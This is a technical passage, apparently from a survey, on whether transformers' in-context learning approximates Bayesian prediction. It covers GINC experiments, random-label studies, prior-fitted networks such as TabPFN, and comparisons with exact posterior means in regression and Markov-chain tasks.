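Xie and colleagues built a dataset called GINC (Generative IN-Context learning dataset) to test whether trained networks behave like the ideal predictor. Each hidden state combines one of 10 entities, which stand for things like Einstein, with one of 10 properties, which stand for things like nationality. A fixed 10-by-10 table gives the token for each combination. The entity stays the same in at least 90% of steps, while the property changes quickly. Each concept is a transition table for the properties, and the 5 concepts are equally likely. The training set has 1,000 documents totaling about 10 million tokens.

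The prompts had 0 to 64 demonstrations of 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens, with 2,500 prompts for each combination. Xie and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was the most probable token under the prompt's own concept. They trained transformers of three sizes and an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network. In all the networks, accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the demonstrations. The table gives their results with 64 demonstrations of 10 tokens, for three vocabulary sizes.

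| Network | Accuracy, 50 tokens | Accuracy, 100 tokens | Accuracy, 150 tokens | Validation loss, 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 60.2% | 67.4% | 92.8% | 1.50 |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 81.2% | 84.6% | 98.4% | 1.33 |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 84.7% | 88.7% | 98.1% | 1.33 |
| LSTM | 95.8% | 95.8% | 99.2% | 1.35 |

A larger vocabulary makes the task easier because fewer hidden states share a token, so each token gives more information about the state behind it. The LSTM had the fewest weights and a slightly higher loss than the two larger transformers, yet with a vocabulary of 50 tokens its accuracy was more than ten points higher than theirs. Xie and colleagues suggest that an LSTM may be more like a hidden Markov model. Two networks can therefore predict documents about equally well and still differ widely on prompts, which is consistent with the argument from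 log loss. Accuracy also rose from 12 to 16 layers at equal loss, but the uncertainty on those two accuracies (±7.1 and ±3.4 points) is too large for this to be strong evidence.

When Xie and colleagues trained on data with a single concept, in-context learning disappeared, and accuracy no longer rose with the number of demonstrations. It also disappeared when they trained on data with random transitions, even though that data contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens, including the unusual ones found in prompts. So exposure to unusual transitions was not enough, and in-context learning required documents that differed in their concepts. A transformer trained on the normal data also failed to learn in context when the prompts came from five new concepts.

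Xie and colleagues tested the 4-layer transformer on all 24 orders of each of ten sets of four demonstrations, and its accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points within a set. Order doesn't affect a Bayesian predictor's predictions for coin flips, but it can for these documents, because the entity tends to persist and the last demonstration therefore affects the prediction of what comes next. Some of the variation could be correct inference from an unusual document, and some could be the network's error.

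Calculating the posterior predictive exactly would distinguish the two, and this is feasible with 5 concepts and 100 hidden states. However, the experiments compare the networks' outputs only with the right answers. They show that training on a mixture of concepts can produce in-context learning, but not that a network's outputs match those of a Bayesian predictor.

### What the theorem takes for granted

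The first theorem assumes that $\theta^*$ belongs to the family of concepts that generated the training documents. But people often give language models tasks they have just made up, and a Bayesian predictor can't learn a task that its prior rules out. Models trained on GINC fail on new concepts, which is consistent with this limit. Xie and colleagues reply that a new task may combine familiar parts. A model that has learned operations such as copying and reordering could apply them to content it never saw them used with in training. GINC has only 5 concepts, so it gives a model little to recombine.

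Hahn and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, prove a theorem about tasks built from familiar parts. They replace the list of hidden Markov models with a grammar that builds documents from reusable operations, such as "name the capital of this country" and "repeat this operation for several countries". Each document is generated by a tree of operations, and the tree's description length $D$ is its number of nodes. The grammar generates a tree with probability at least $e^{-\rho D}$ for some constant $\rho$, so every task that the operations can express has nonzero prior probability, and the lower bound on that probability is higher for simpler tasks.

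Consider a prompt that lists countries with their capitals. It could be a coincidental string of words or the product of one repeated operation. If the grammar can express repetition cheaply, the repeated operation soon becomes the far more probable explanation. Hahn and Goyal show that over prompts with 0 to $n-1$ demonstrations, the ideal predictor's expected number of errors is at most of the order of

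$$R_n+D[\tau]$$

where $D[\tau]$ is the description length of the task and $R_n$ is the additional length needed to repeat it $n$ times. The reasoning resembles the compression bound of $-\log_2p(\theta^*)$ bits. A wrong answer means that the right one had a probability of at most one half, which costs at least one bit, so a limited total loss allows only a limited number of errors. If $R_n$ grows more slowly than $n$, the error rate goes to zero. In a plain context-free grammar, which generates the parts of a sentence independently of one another, $R_n$ is infinite and the guarantee is empty. Hahn and Goyal point out that natural languages have constructions that do repeat an operation, such as lists.

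They also trained transformers on text from a grammar of this kind, and the models could combine skills that had never occurred together in the training data. This answers part of the objection, since a prior over combinations covers far more tasks than anyone could list. Such a prior still doesn't cover a task that needs an operation absent from training.

Xie and colleagues also assume that the network fits the pretraining distribution exactly, and their theorem holds only in the limit of infinitely many demonstrations. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, relax both restrictions and allow mixtures of almost any kind of source. They use the framework of probably approximately correct learning, which bounds the number of examples a learner needs to come within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible error with probability at least $1-\delta$. In their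 setting, the required number of demonstrations grows only polynomially in $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$, again because the likelihood ratio of a wrong task to the right one falls exponentially with the number of demonstrations.

Two of the assumptions that Wies and colleagues call mild are demanding. The first is that the network's predictions stay within a small distance of the true probabilities after every possible text. Low training loss doesn't ensure this for few-shot prompts. The second, required by their central lemma, is that each demonstration provides more than $8\log(1/c_2)$ nats of evidence, where $c_2$ is a lower bound on the probability of any character in any context. With an alphabet of 100 characters, $c_2$ is at most 1/100, so each demonstration must provide at least about 37 nats. A long review might provide that much, but "Albert Einstein was German" could hardly do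 so. The guarantee for finite prompts therefore doesn't cover the nationality example that Xie and colleagues began with.

Wakayama and Suzuki's bound on the Bayes gap doesn't assume an exact fit either. But their network trains on sequences already in prompt form, so the mismatch between prompts and documents doesn't arise.

### Demonstrations with random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found that false demonstrations usually hurt performance only slightly, although they should do damage if demonstrations are evidence about a task. They gave models 16 demonstrations and replaced the correct labels with random ones, so a review that praised a film could be labeled "negative". Across six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion weights, and up to 26 datasets, performance fell by 0 to 5 percentage points in nearly all cases. The average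 drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions, and the models still did much better than with no demonstrations.

Other changes hurt performance more. When Min and colleagues replaced the input texts with random sentences from elsewhere, performance fell by 3 to 16 points in most settings. When they used random English words as labels, it fell by 5 to 16 points for models that predicted the label from the input. With the labels or the inputs removed altogether, the models did about as poorly as with no demonstrations, or worse. Min and colleagues conclude that the demonstrations mainly show which kinds of text and label to expect and in what format, and that the models had already learned in pretraining how inputs relate to labels.

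In the theory of Xie and colleagues, every token of a demonstration provides evidence about the concept, so the inputs and the format can identify it even when the labels are wrong. Wies and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that their guarantee still holds when the prompt's labels are randomly flipped.

But this reply works only with a suitable prior. Suppose that under a "sentiment" concept the right label follows a review with probability 0.95, and that under a rival concept the labels are chosen by coin toss. When half of the labels are wrong, each demonstration favours the coin-toss concept by 0.83 nats on average, which gives odds of about 590,000 to 1 after 16 demonstrations. Unless the coin-toss concept had an extremely low prior probability, a Bayesian predictor would conclude that the labels are noise and stop using the review to predict them. If the right label has a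 probability of only 0.6 under the sentiment concept, however, the same 16 demonstrations favour the coin toss by only 1.4 to 1. The result is therefore compatible with Bayesian prediction only for some priors and likelihoods, and nobody had specified these for the models in advance.

Later results made labels look more important. Min and colleagues themselves report a drop of nearly 14 points for one model on a dataset of financial news, and they cite work by Kim and colleagues (2022) showing that systematically reversed labels substantially lowered classification performance. Pan and colleagues (2023) compared random labels with correct labels under uninformative names, such as "0" and "1" for negative and positive. Performance with random labels depended on neither model size nor the number of demonstrations, but it improved with both when the names were uninformative and the models had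 to learn their meaning from the prompt. Models can evidently use the labels, even if familiar tasks often don't require it.

### Selecting a task and then adjusting it

Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, explain both kinds of result with a single prior. They had no formula for the optimal prediction under hidden Markov models, so they used linear regression, in which a task is a slope $w$ that relates an input $x$ to an output $y$ with some noise. In their prior, tasks form groups. Each group has typical inputs and a typical slope, and the slopes of individual tasks vary around it. Demonstrations change the posterior by re-weighting the groups and shifting the estimated slope within each group. Lin and Lee show that, under mild assumptions, re-weighting has the larger effect when there are few demonstrations, so the predictor retrieves a known kind of task.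 With many demonstrations, shifting has the larger effect, and the predictor learns the new slope.

A small calculation shows how this can make a few demonstrations worse than none. Tasks come from two equally common groups, one with slopes and inputs around 1 and the other with slopes and inputs around −1. Within each group, slopes have a standard deviation of 0.2, and inputs and outputs vary with a standard deviation of 1. The prompt presents an unusual task with a slope of −0.5 but inputs at 1, so every demonstration pairs $x=1$ with $y=-0.5$. For a query at $x=1$, the Bayesian predictor outputs 0.76 with no demonstrations, 0.86 with two, 0.57 with ten and −0.2 with a hundred. The first few inputs raise the probability the predictor assigns to the wrong group, and the outputs pull its slope estimate towards −0.5 only after more demonstrations.

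Lin and Lee call this pattern early ascent, because the error rises before it falls. They propose that it explains why large models sometimes do worse with a few demonstrations than with none, as GPT-3 did on LAMBADA with one demonstration. Xie and colleagues had found the same pattern in a variant of GINC with 12 concepts and more predictable transitions, and suspected that the unfamiliar structure of the prompt lowered accuracy at first. Both explanations are Bayesian, but Lin and Lee's would apply even if prompts looked exactly like training data.

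Lin and Lee's analysis also predicts that random labels become harmful as the number of demonstrations grows. A few demonstrations with wrong labels can still retrieve the right group, but with enough of them the predictor starts to fit the labels themselves, and its error rises. Min and colleagues had seen little effect from the number of demonstrations, but they had tested relatively few. With longer prompts, Lin and Lee observed the predicted rise in error in several large models, including Llama 2 and GPT-4. This is better evidence than a reinterpretation of known results, because nobody had reported the effect before. It supports a prior that makes some tasks much more probable than others and rules none out, but it doesn't support the particular groups of slopes they used.

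Other researchers have defined concepts differently. According to Mao and colleagues, Wang and colleagues (2023) replaced the hidden Markov model with a topic model, in which each concept is a topic with its own word frequencies and word order does not matter. Zhou and colleagues also list a Bayesian account by Jiang (2023), tested on synthetic data. Because there are many candidate priors for natural text, a good fit to one of them is weak evidence of which prior a language model has.

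## Networks trained on a prior that is written down

We can be much more certain about a network's prior if its designers write it themselves. A *prior-fitted network* is a transformer trained on artificial datasets that a program draws from a chosen prior. After training, the network takes a real dataset as its prompt and predicts the label of a new case without changing its weights. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method as a fast substitute for exact Bayesian prediction, which usually requires too much computation.

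The small network trained on the factory's coins was a simple prior-fitted network. Müller and colleagues use examples that pair inputs with a label, such as a patient's measurements with a diagnosis. A latent task is then a rule that relates the inputs to the label.

### Training on artificial datasets

The training loop is a form of meta-learning and repeats five steps:

1. Draw a task from the prior. It could be a random curve, or a small neural network with random weights.
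2. Draw $N$ inputs at random and use the task to compute a label for each.
3. Pick a random number $n$ below $N$. Give the transformer $n$ examples with their labels and the remaining inputs without labels.
4. Have the transformer predict a probability distribution for each hidden label, and adjust the weights to lower the total log loss on the true labels.
5. Discard the dataset and start again with a new task.

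By the log-loss identity, any reduction in the expected loss brings the network closer to the posterior predictive under the designers' prior. Müller and colleagues point out that overfitting is impossible because no dataset is repeated. A single network learns to predict from datasets of different sizes because $n$ varies.

The transformer also has no positional encoding. The labelled examples attend to one another, and each query attends to the labelled examples but not to other queries. Reordering the examples therefore can't change a prediction, which is correct when the examples are independent given the task.

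For categorical labels, the network outputs a probability for each category. For real-valued labels, Müller and colleagues divide the number line into bins, and the network outputs a probability for each bin. They set the boundaries from a large sample of artificial labels, so that all bins are equally probable under the prior. For example, four bins for labels that follow a standard normal distribution have boundaries at about −0.67, 0 and 0.67. If the network gives the bin from 0 to 0.67 a probability of 0.4, the predicted density throughout that bin is $0.4/0.67\approx0.60$. The two outermost bins extend to infinity, so their density tapers off like one side of a bell curve. With enough bins, this output can approximate nearly any distribution, including one with two peaks.

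### Paying for inference in advance

Researchers usually compute a posterior predictive by first approximating the posterior over tasks and then averaging the tasks' forecasts. *Markov chain Monte Carlo* takes a random walk through the possible tasks that, in the long run, visits each one in proportion to its posterior probability. A long enough walk can in principle make the average as accurate as desired, but a single dataset may take thousands of steps. *Variational inference* picks a simple family of distributions, such as an independent normal distribution for each parameter, and searches for the member closest to the posterior. This is usually faster, but if the family doesn't contain the posterior, some error remains however long the search runs.

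Both methods start from scratch with every dataset and need a formula for the prior and the likelihood. A prior-fitted network needs only a program that generates samples. Müller and colleagues wrote a 55-line program that draws random pen strokes as a crude prior for handwritten characters. Generating such a drawing is easy, but calculating its probability would require summing over all the sets of strokes that could have produced it.

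Prior-fitted networks are a form of *amortized inference*, in which the designers train a network once and a forward pass then returns an approximate answer for any new dataset. In one test, the tasks were small neural networks with random weights, and each dataset had 100 labelled examples. The trained transformer was about 1,000 times faster than a variational method at the same accuracy, and about 10,000 times faster than a Markov chain method called NUTS. These figures leave out training time, which was at most a few days on one graphics processor for any of the networks, so someone with a single dataset to analyse might do better with one of the slower methods.

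The guarantees are also weaker, because a low training loss ensures accuracy only on average over datasets drawn from the prior. An average KL divergence of 0.001 nats can include an error of 1 nat on one dataset in a thousand, and a user can't tell from the output whether theirs is that dataset. A user who distrusts a Markov chain's answer can run the chain for longer, but rerunning the network on the same input gives the same answer.

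### Agreement with exact predictions

To check the approximation, Müller and colleagues needed a prior whose posterior predictive they could calculate. They used a *Gaussian process*, a prior over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. A kernel $\kappa(x,x')$ gives the covariance between the values at $x$ and $x'$, and is larger the closer together the inputs are. Given inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with labels $Y$, the posterior predictive at a new input $x$ is a normal distribution with mean and variance

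$$\mu=k^\top(G+\sigma^2I)^{-1}Y,\qquad \tau=\kappa(x,x)+\sigma^2-k^\top(G+\sigma^2I)^{-1}k$$

Here $G$ is the matrix of covariances between the observed inputs, $k$ is the vector of covariances between them and $x$, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise. With the kernel that Müller and colleagues used, almost no noise and a single observed label of 1, the forecast at a distance of 0.3 from the observed input has mean 0.88 and standard deviation 0.47. At a distance of 0.9, the mean is 0.32 and the standard deviation is 0.95. A network that matches the posterior predictive must therefore reproduce both the mean and the growth in uncertainty with distance.

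The network's means and 95% intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. On test datasets with five inputs and up to 2,000 examples, its log loss came very close to the exact predictor's, and more training brought it closer. Müller and colleagues then made the kernel's settings uncertain too, which leaves no exact formula. The network came closer to the true posterior predictive, as judged by log loss, than both standard approximations, and was more than 200 times faster than either.

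In *Universal priors* (2026), a transformer estimates parameters drawn from one of 2, 5 or 10 possible priors, without knowing which. The gap between its estimates and those of the exact Bayesian estimator was much smaller than the gap between that estimator and the best achievable when the prior is known. However, the test used only priors for which the second gap is fairly large, so this is a lenient standard of closeness.

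These results show that transformers trained on log loss can approximate Bayesian prediction on new datasets, so doing this in a forward pass isn't too complicated for a transformer. The results aren't evidence that language models do this, because Müller and colleagues set out to build a Bayesian predictor. They drew independent tasks, made the network insensitive to the order of examples, and tested it on data from the same prior, whereas developers of language models don't control the tasks in web text.

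### Networks that output a posterior

Different posteriors can give the same forecast for a single label. After 7 heads in ten tosses, a forecaster with a uniform prior gives heads on the next toss a probability of 0.667, and so does a forecaster who is certain that the bias is 0.667. But the first gives two heads in a row a probability of $\frac{8}{12}\times\frac{9}{13}\approx0.462$ and the second $0.667^2\approx0.444$, because the first would raise the probability of heads after seeing another head. Scientists also often care about the parameters themselves, such as the effect of a drug, rather than the next observation.

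Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?*, trained transformers to produce samples from the posterior over parameters. Each training case pairs parameters drawn from the prior with a dataset generated from them. The network takes the dataset as input and learns a velocity field that depends on it. To produce a sample, a program draws a random point from a normal distribution and moves it along the field for a fixed time. Training adjusts the field so that the end points follow the posterior. This doesn't require computing the posterior, because the parameters that generated each dataset are a sample from it.

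Reuter and colleagues tested transformers on generalized linear models (an extension of linear regression), mixtures of normal distributions, and factor analysis, which explains many measurements by a few hidden variables. They report that the transformers' samples were very similar to those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an accurate Markov chain method, and better than those from several variational methods. Transformers can therefore compute approximate posteriors explicitly when their training requires it, but training a network only to forecast labels does not require this.

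The network in *TabMosaic* (Kim, Hong and Park, 2026) outputs only predictions, but it can predict any set of missing cells in a table jointly. With earlier networks, users had to fill in the cells one at a time, and training did nothing to make the result independent of the order. Kim and colleagues prove that the joint posterior predictive over the whole set minimizes their training loss. They report that their network ranked first against 20 other methods on 48 real tables, both at filling in missing cells and at generating new rows.

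### TabPFN and real tables

Gaussian processes are a convenient test, but most real tables mix numbers with categories and have missing values and outliers. For decades, the usual choice for such data was *gradient-boosted trees*, popularly implemented in XGBoost, which add up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it.

Müller and colleagues compared a prior-fitted network with XGBoost on about twenty real datasets, with only 30 labelled examples each. They sampled from the prior by drawing a random neural-network architecture, then random weights for it. Among eight methods, the prior-fitted network had the best average rank, 2.79 against 3.36 for XGBoost. Its predicted probabilities also matched the observed frequencies better, with an average calibration error of 0.025 against 0.066. The network took 13 seconds on all the datasets, while XGBoost took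 about 21 hours, mostly because it had to search for good settings on each one. Training the network took 3 hours and 14 minutes. Müller and colleagues had tuned the prior on six other real datasets, so they did not choose it entirely before seeing real data.

The best-known successor is TabPFN, which Hollmann, Müller and colleagues presented in *Nature* in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025). Its prior consists of *structural causal models*, in which each variable is a function of its causes plus noise. To make a training table, the program draws a random network of causes and random functions, generates values for all the variables, and picks some as inputs and one as the label. The label may be a cause of some inputs, as when a doctor predicts a disease from the symptoms it causes.

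The review *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists the priors used by successive versions and the largest tables each can handle, though these size limits are not strict.

| Version | Prior | Rows | Input columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | Causal models and random neural networks | 1,000 | 100 |
| TabPFN v2 (the *Nature* version) | Causal models | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | Causal models, enriched | 50,000 | 2,000 |
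| TabPFN-3 | Causal models, enriched | 1,000,000 | 200 |

According to the developers' report *TabPFN-3* (2026), version 2 was the first network of this kind to beat tuned gradient-boosted trees on standard benchmarks, and version 3 improved significantly on version 2.5. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a newer release. Competitors now include Google's TabFM. Users outside machine learning have also adopted the method. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) applies versions 3 and 3.5 to materials such as explosives, and reports that prediction took a fraction of the time needed to tune and fit XGBoost.

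Independent comparisons on medical data are less favourable. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports the result in its title. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scored higher than XGBoost on a diabetes dataset (0.842 to 0.828) and a heart-disease dataset (0.901 to 0.885), but these leads are no larger than the reported uncertainties. XGBoost scored higher on two collections of intensive-care records, MIMIC (0.819 to 0.792) and eICU (0.792 to 0.759), by margins well beyond the uncertainties.

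TabPFN's wins and losses don't show how closely it follows the posterior predictive, because nobody can calculate that for its prior. A network could win with a rough approximation if its prior suits the tables, or lose with a perfect approximation if its prior is wrong.

### When the prior is wrong

Nagler (2023), in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, analyses what a Bayesian predictor does when the true process is not among the tasks its prior allows. Under certain regularity conditions, its predictions converge to those of the allowed task with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. This is why a predictor with the factory prior settles on 0.8 for a coin of bias 0.7. If the prior is broad enough, the nearest task will be close to the truth, and the remaining error may be too small to matter. However, a predictor may need a lot of data to rule out irrelevant tasks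 if its prior spreads probability over many of them.

Designers can try to correct the prior with real data. The credit-risk review describes Real-TabPFN, which starts from version 2 of TabPFN and continues training on real tables. This may bring the network closer to its users' tables, but its effective prior is then no longer written down, a problem that language models have on a larger scale.

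Even a suitable prior doesn't guarantee good predictions everywhere. In *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026) compared a prior-fitted network with a Gaussian process on house prices in Sacramento. The two agreed closely except in areas with no nearby sales. Forecasts depend most on the prior in those areas, so agreement where data are plentiful is weak evidence about them.

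### More examples than in training

The first TabPFN was trained on datasets of up to 1,023 examples, but its predictions kept improving with larger ones. According to Kang and colleagues, version 2 was trained on at most 2,048 examples and remained highly competitive at up to 10,000. A Bayesian predictor normally improves with more data, but Nagler argues that this can't explain the network's improvement. The network learned to imitate the posterior predictive only at the dataset sizes used in training, and there is no reason to believe it behaves like a Bayesian predictor with any prior at other sizes.

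He therefore treats the trained network as a fixed formula that turns a dataset into a prediction. Write $q$ for the predicted probability of a label, $p_0$ for its true probability, and $\mathbb E[q]$ for the average prediction over random datasets of size $n$. The error splits into

$$q-p_0=\underbrace{\big(q-\mathbb E[q]\big)}_{\text{variance}}+\underbrace{\big(\mathbb E[q]-p_0\big)}_{\text{bias}}$$

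The first part depends on which examples happen to be in the dataset. Nagler proves that it vanishes if the effect of any one example shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$. A one-layer transformer meets this condition because its attention weights sum to one and each example's share falls roughly as $1/n$. The result holds for any parameters training produces, so the transformer's predictions become more stable with more data even if it learned nothing about large datasets.

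The bias need not vanish as examples accumulate. A cruder formula averages the labels of all examples within a fixed distance of the query. If the true probability of a positive label is 0.9 at the query but averages 0.75 over that neighbourhood, the prediction is typically within about 0.04 of 0.75 with 100 examples in the neighbourhood, and within about 0.004 with 10,000. The prediction therefore converges to 0.75 instead of 0.9. The bias would vanish only if the neighbourhood shrank as examples accumulated. Nagler proves more generally that, over a rich enough set of tasks, the bias can vanish only if distant examples eventually stop affecting the prediction. Ordinary attention gives every example some weight, so it doesn't meet this condition.

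He tested the first TabPFN on 500 simulated datasets with five inputs and a label probability that followed a sine wave. The variance fell as $1/n$, as predicted. The bias fell until about 1,000 examples, near the largest dataset size used in training, and then levelled off. The improvement beyond that size therefore came mainly from averaging out noise. When he gave the network only the examples nearest to each query (60 for a dataset of 10,000), the bias kept falling, though the variance was slightly higher.

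*Universal priors* gives a more Bayesian account of longer inputs. Its theorems assume that the network then follows an *α-posterior*, which raises the likelihood to a power $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ below 1, the network would give the evidence less than full weight, so it would still learn from the extra data, but too slowly. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$, for example, the 256-to-1 odds from ten tosses of the factory's coin would become 16 to 1, and the forecast would drop from 0.798 to 0.765.

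Kang and colleagues examine the role of the architecture, using Gaussian processes so that they can compute the exact answer. They construct weights with which each attention layer performs one step of an iterative method for calculating the mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau$, and a small final network converts these into bin probabilities. The distance from the exact posterior predictive is then at most of the order of

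$$e^{-(1-\rho)L}+\delta+\frac1C+\varepsilon$$

$L$ is the number of layers, $C$ the number of bins, $\delta$ the error of the final network and $\varepsilon$ the probability of a label outside the range of the bins. $\rho$, between 0 and 1, measures how slowly the iteration converges on the given dataset. In experiments with 2 to 32 layers and 16 to 256 bins, the error of trained networks fell as the number of layers or bins increased. It fell roughly as a power of $L$, more slowly than the exponential term in the bound. The bound applies to hand-picked weights on one dataset, so trained networks needn't achieve that rate on average.

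The construction also shows how a network can fail outside its training range. Each layer corrects the current estimate by a fixed step size times the remaining discrepancy. In the simplest case, this multiplies the error by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ grows in proportion to the number of examples. If $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=15$ for 100 examples, the factor is −0.5 and the error halves in size with each layer. For 200 examples, $\lambda=30$ and the factor is −2, so the error doubles instead. If the attention weights sum to one, as in standard transformers, $\lambda$ stays within a fixed range and the iteration remains stable.

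Kang and colleagues trained networks with and without normalized weights on datasets of 64 to 128 examples and tested them on 40 to 200. Normalization kept the error stable outside the training range, where it otherwise rose sharply, but it wasn't enough for much larger datasets. In tests on up to 1,024 examples, more layers and a wider range of training sizes both helped, but any given network's approximation error still grew with the size of the dataset. The theory predicts this because the iteration converges more slowly on larger datasets, while the number of layers is fixed. For one common kernel, their guarantee requires a depth proportional to the number of examples, though they don't claim that practical networks follow the same law. They show that suitable weights exist, but not that standard training finds them, and they leave open when trained transformers work this way.

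## Transformers compared with the Bayes-optimal predictor when the prior is known

Müller and colleagues and Kang and colleagues compared their networks with exact posterior predictives, but both groups had set out to build Bayesian predictors. The design of a transformer of the kind used for language is less suited to this task, because it processes its examples in order and nothing in its design makes the order irrelevant.

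Researchers train a transformer on tasks freshly sampled from a prior they choose, then compare its predictions on new sequences with the exact posterior predictive. Because they fixed the prior before training, they can't explain away a mismatch by choosing a different one afterwards. The comparison tests only the network's outputs, not the circuits that produce them.

### Ridge regression as a posterior mean

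Linear regression is the easiest family to work out. Each demonstration pairs an input $x$ with an output $y=wx+\text{noise}$, and the latent task is the weight $w$. Suppose $w$ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$, and the noise is normal with variance $\sigma^2$. After $n$ demonstrations, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(w\mid\text{data})=-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^n(y_i-wx_i)^2-\frac{w^2}{2\tau^2}+\text{constant}$$

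This is quadratic in $w$, so the posterior is a normal distribution and its mean lies at the peak. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat w=\frac{\sum_i x_iy_i}{\sum_i x_i^2+\lambda},\qquad\lambda=\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

This is called *ridge regression*, which is ordinary least squares with a penalty of $\lambda w^2$ on the weight. If both variances are 1 and ten demonstrations all have $x=1$ and $y=3$, least squares gives a weight of 3, while the posterior mean is $30/11\approx2.73$. With a hundred such demonstrations, the posterior mean is $300/101\approx2.97$. With several inputs per demonstration, the formula becomes $\hat w=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y$, where the rows of $X$ are the inputs. The regression experiments train networks on squared error, so the Bayes-optimal prediction for a new input is the dot product of $\hat w$ and that input.

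Without noise, $\lambda$ goes to zero and ridge regression turns into least squares. If there are fewer examples than weights, many weight vectors fit perfectly, and the posterior mean is the shortest of them. For example, if the only example has input (1, 1) and output 2, any two weights that sum to 2 will fit, and the posterior mean is (1, 1).

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) started this line of experiments with noiseless linear functions. The researchers trained a transformer from scratch on random linear functions of 20 inputs, and on new functions it did about as well as least squares. When only a few of the function's weights were nonzero, the transformer nearly matched Lasso, a standard method that penalizes the absolute size of the weights. On functions computed by small neural networks, it did about as well as a network trained on the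 demonstrations by gradient descent.

Of these results, only the one for ordinary linear functions compares a transformer with the Bayes-optimal predictor. Lasso works well for sparse weights, but it doesn't compute the posterior mean, so we learn little about whether the transformer was Bayesian from the fact that it nearly matched Lasso.

### Averaging over kinds of task

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2024), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, made the comparison with exact posterior means for many more families, including mixtures. One mixture had two equally common groups of linear functions with ten inputs. The first input's weight was always 3 in one group and always −3 in the other, and the remaining nine weights came from a standard normal distribution. For such a mixture, the Bayes-optimal prediction is

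$$M(\text{prompt})=\beta_1M_1(\text{prompt})+\beta_2M_2(\text{prompt})$$

where $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the posterior means within the groups and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the posterior probabilities of the groups.

A version with two inputs shows how this differs from picking a group. Suppose the only demonstration has inputs 0.2 and 1 and output 0.8. The second weight must be 0.2 if the first is 3, and 1.4 if the first is −3. A standard normal distribution makes 0.2 about 2.6 times as probable as 1.4, so $\beta_1\approx0.72$. The Bayesian predictor behaves as though the first weight were about 1.3, although no task in the mixture has that first weight. A predictor that picked the more likely group would use 3.

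Panwar and colleagues inferred the weights behind the transformer's predictions by having it predict outputs for 20 different inputs after the same prompt, then solving the resulting linear equations. These weights were almost identical to the Bayesian averages at every prompt length. The researchers argue that a transformer therefore needn't first recognize a task and then solve it, since the formula does both at once. The outputs rule out a hard choice between the groups, but different parts of a network could still compute the $\beta$s and the groups' predictions.

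They report similar agreement for other linear and nonlinear families. For some of these, the exact posterior mean is impractical to compute, so they compared the transformers with Markov chain samples or strong standard methods, which is weaker evidence. They also found that reordering the demonstrations didn't affect accuracy in ordinary linear regression. The networks must have learned this from their training data.

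### The penalty for unneeded complexity

A mixture may contain a simple class of tasks and a flexible class that includes all the simple ones. Fair coins, for example, are among the coins that a uniform prior allows. If both classes can explain the data, a Bayesian predictor weighs them by their *marginal likelihoods*:

$$p(\text{data}\mid\text{class})=\int p(\text{data}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid\text{class})\,d\theta$$

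This is the average probability that the tasks in a class give to the data, so one excellent explanation among many bad ones raises it only a little. Suppose 100 tosses give 50 heads. The best-fitting bias in the flexible class is 0.5, so its best fit is the same as the fair coin's. But the flexible class also spreads its prior over biases like 0.1 and 0.9, which make the data extremely improbable, and its marginal likelihood is 8 times lower than the fair coin's. With 70 heads, the fair coin fits so badly that the flexible class's marginal likelihood is about 430 times higher.

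For a class with $k$ free parameters and $n$ observations, where $n$ is much larger than $k$, a standard approximation is

$$\log p(\text{data}\mid\text{class})\approx\log p(\text{data}\mid\hat\theta)-\frac k2\log n$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the best-fitting task. The first term rewards fit and the second penalizes complexity. The penalty arises automatically from averaging over the parameters. It is also the extra code length a predictor needs while it learns the parameters, which connects it to the compression argument of Elmoznino and colleagues.

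Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, tested whether transformers show this preference on *Markov chains*, sources in which the next token depends only on the last few tokens. The order of a chain is the number of tokens it depends on. With three symbols, a chain of order 1 has 6 free parameters and a chain of order 3 has 54. Any order-1 chain can be written as an order-3 chain that ignores the two older tokens.

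The training data for one transformer was an equal mixture of order-1 and order-3 Markov chains, with new transition probabilities for every sequence. When the prompt came from a new order-3 chain, the network's predictions matched the frequencies with which each symbol had followed earlier occurrences of the last three symbols. When it came from a new order-1 chain, they matched the frequencies after the current symbol alone, so the network did not always use the more flexible order-3 statistics.

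The result carried over to linear regression with 10 or 20 inputs, where half of the tasks used only the first half of the inputs. When a task uses only the first five of ten inputs, a solution with five weights and one with ten can both fit seven noiseless examples perfectly. If all ten inputs mattered, five weights would almost never fit seven outputs exactly, so nearly all the posterior probability goes to the simpler, five-weight class. The transformer's predictions were close to those of the five-weight solution.

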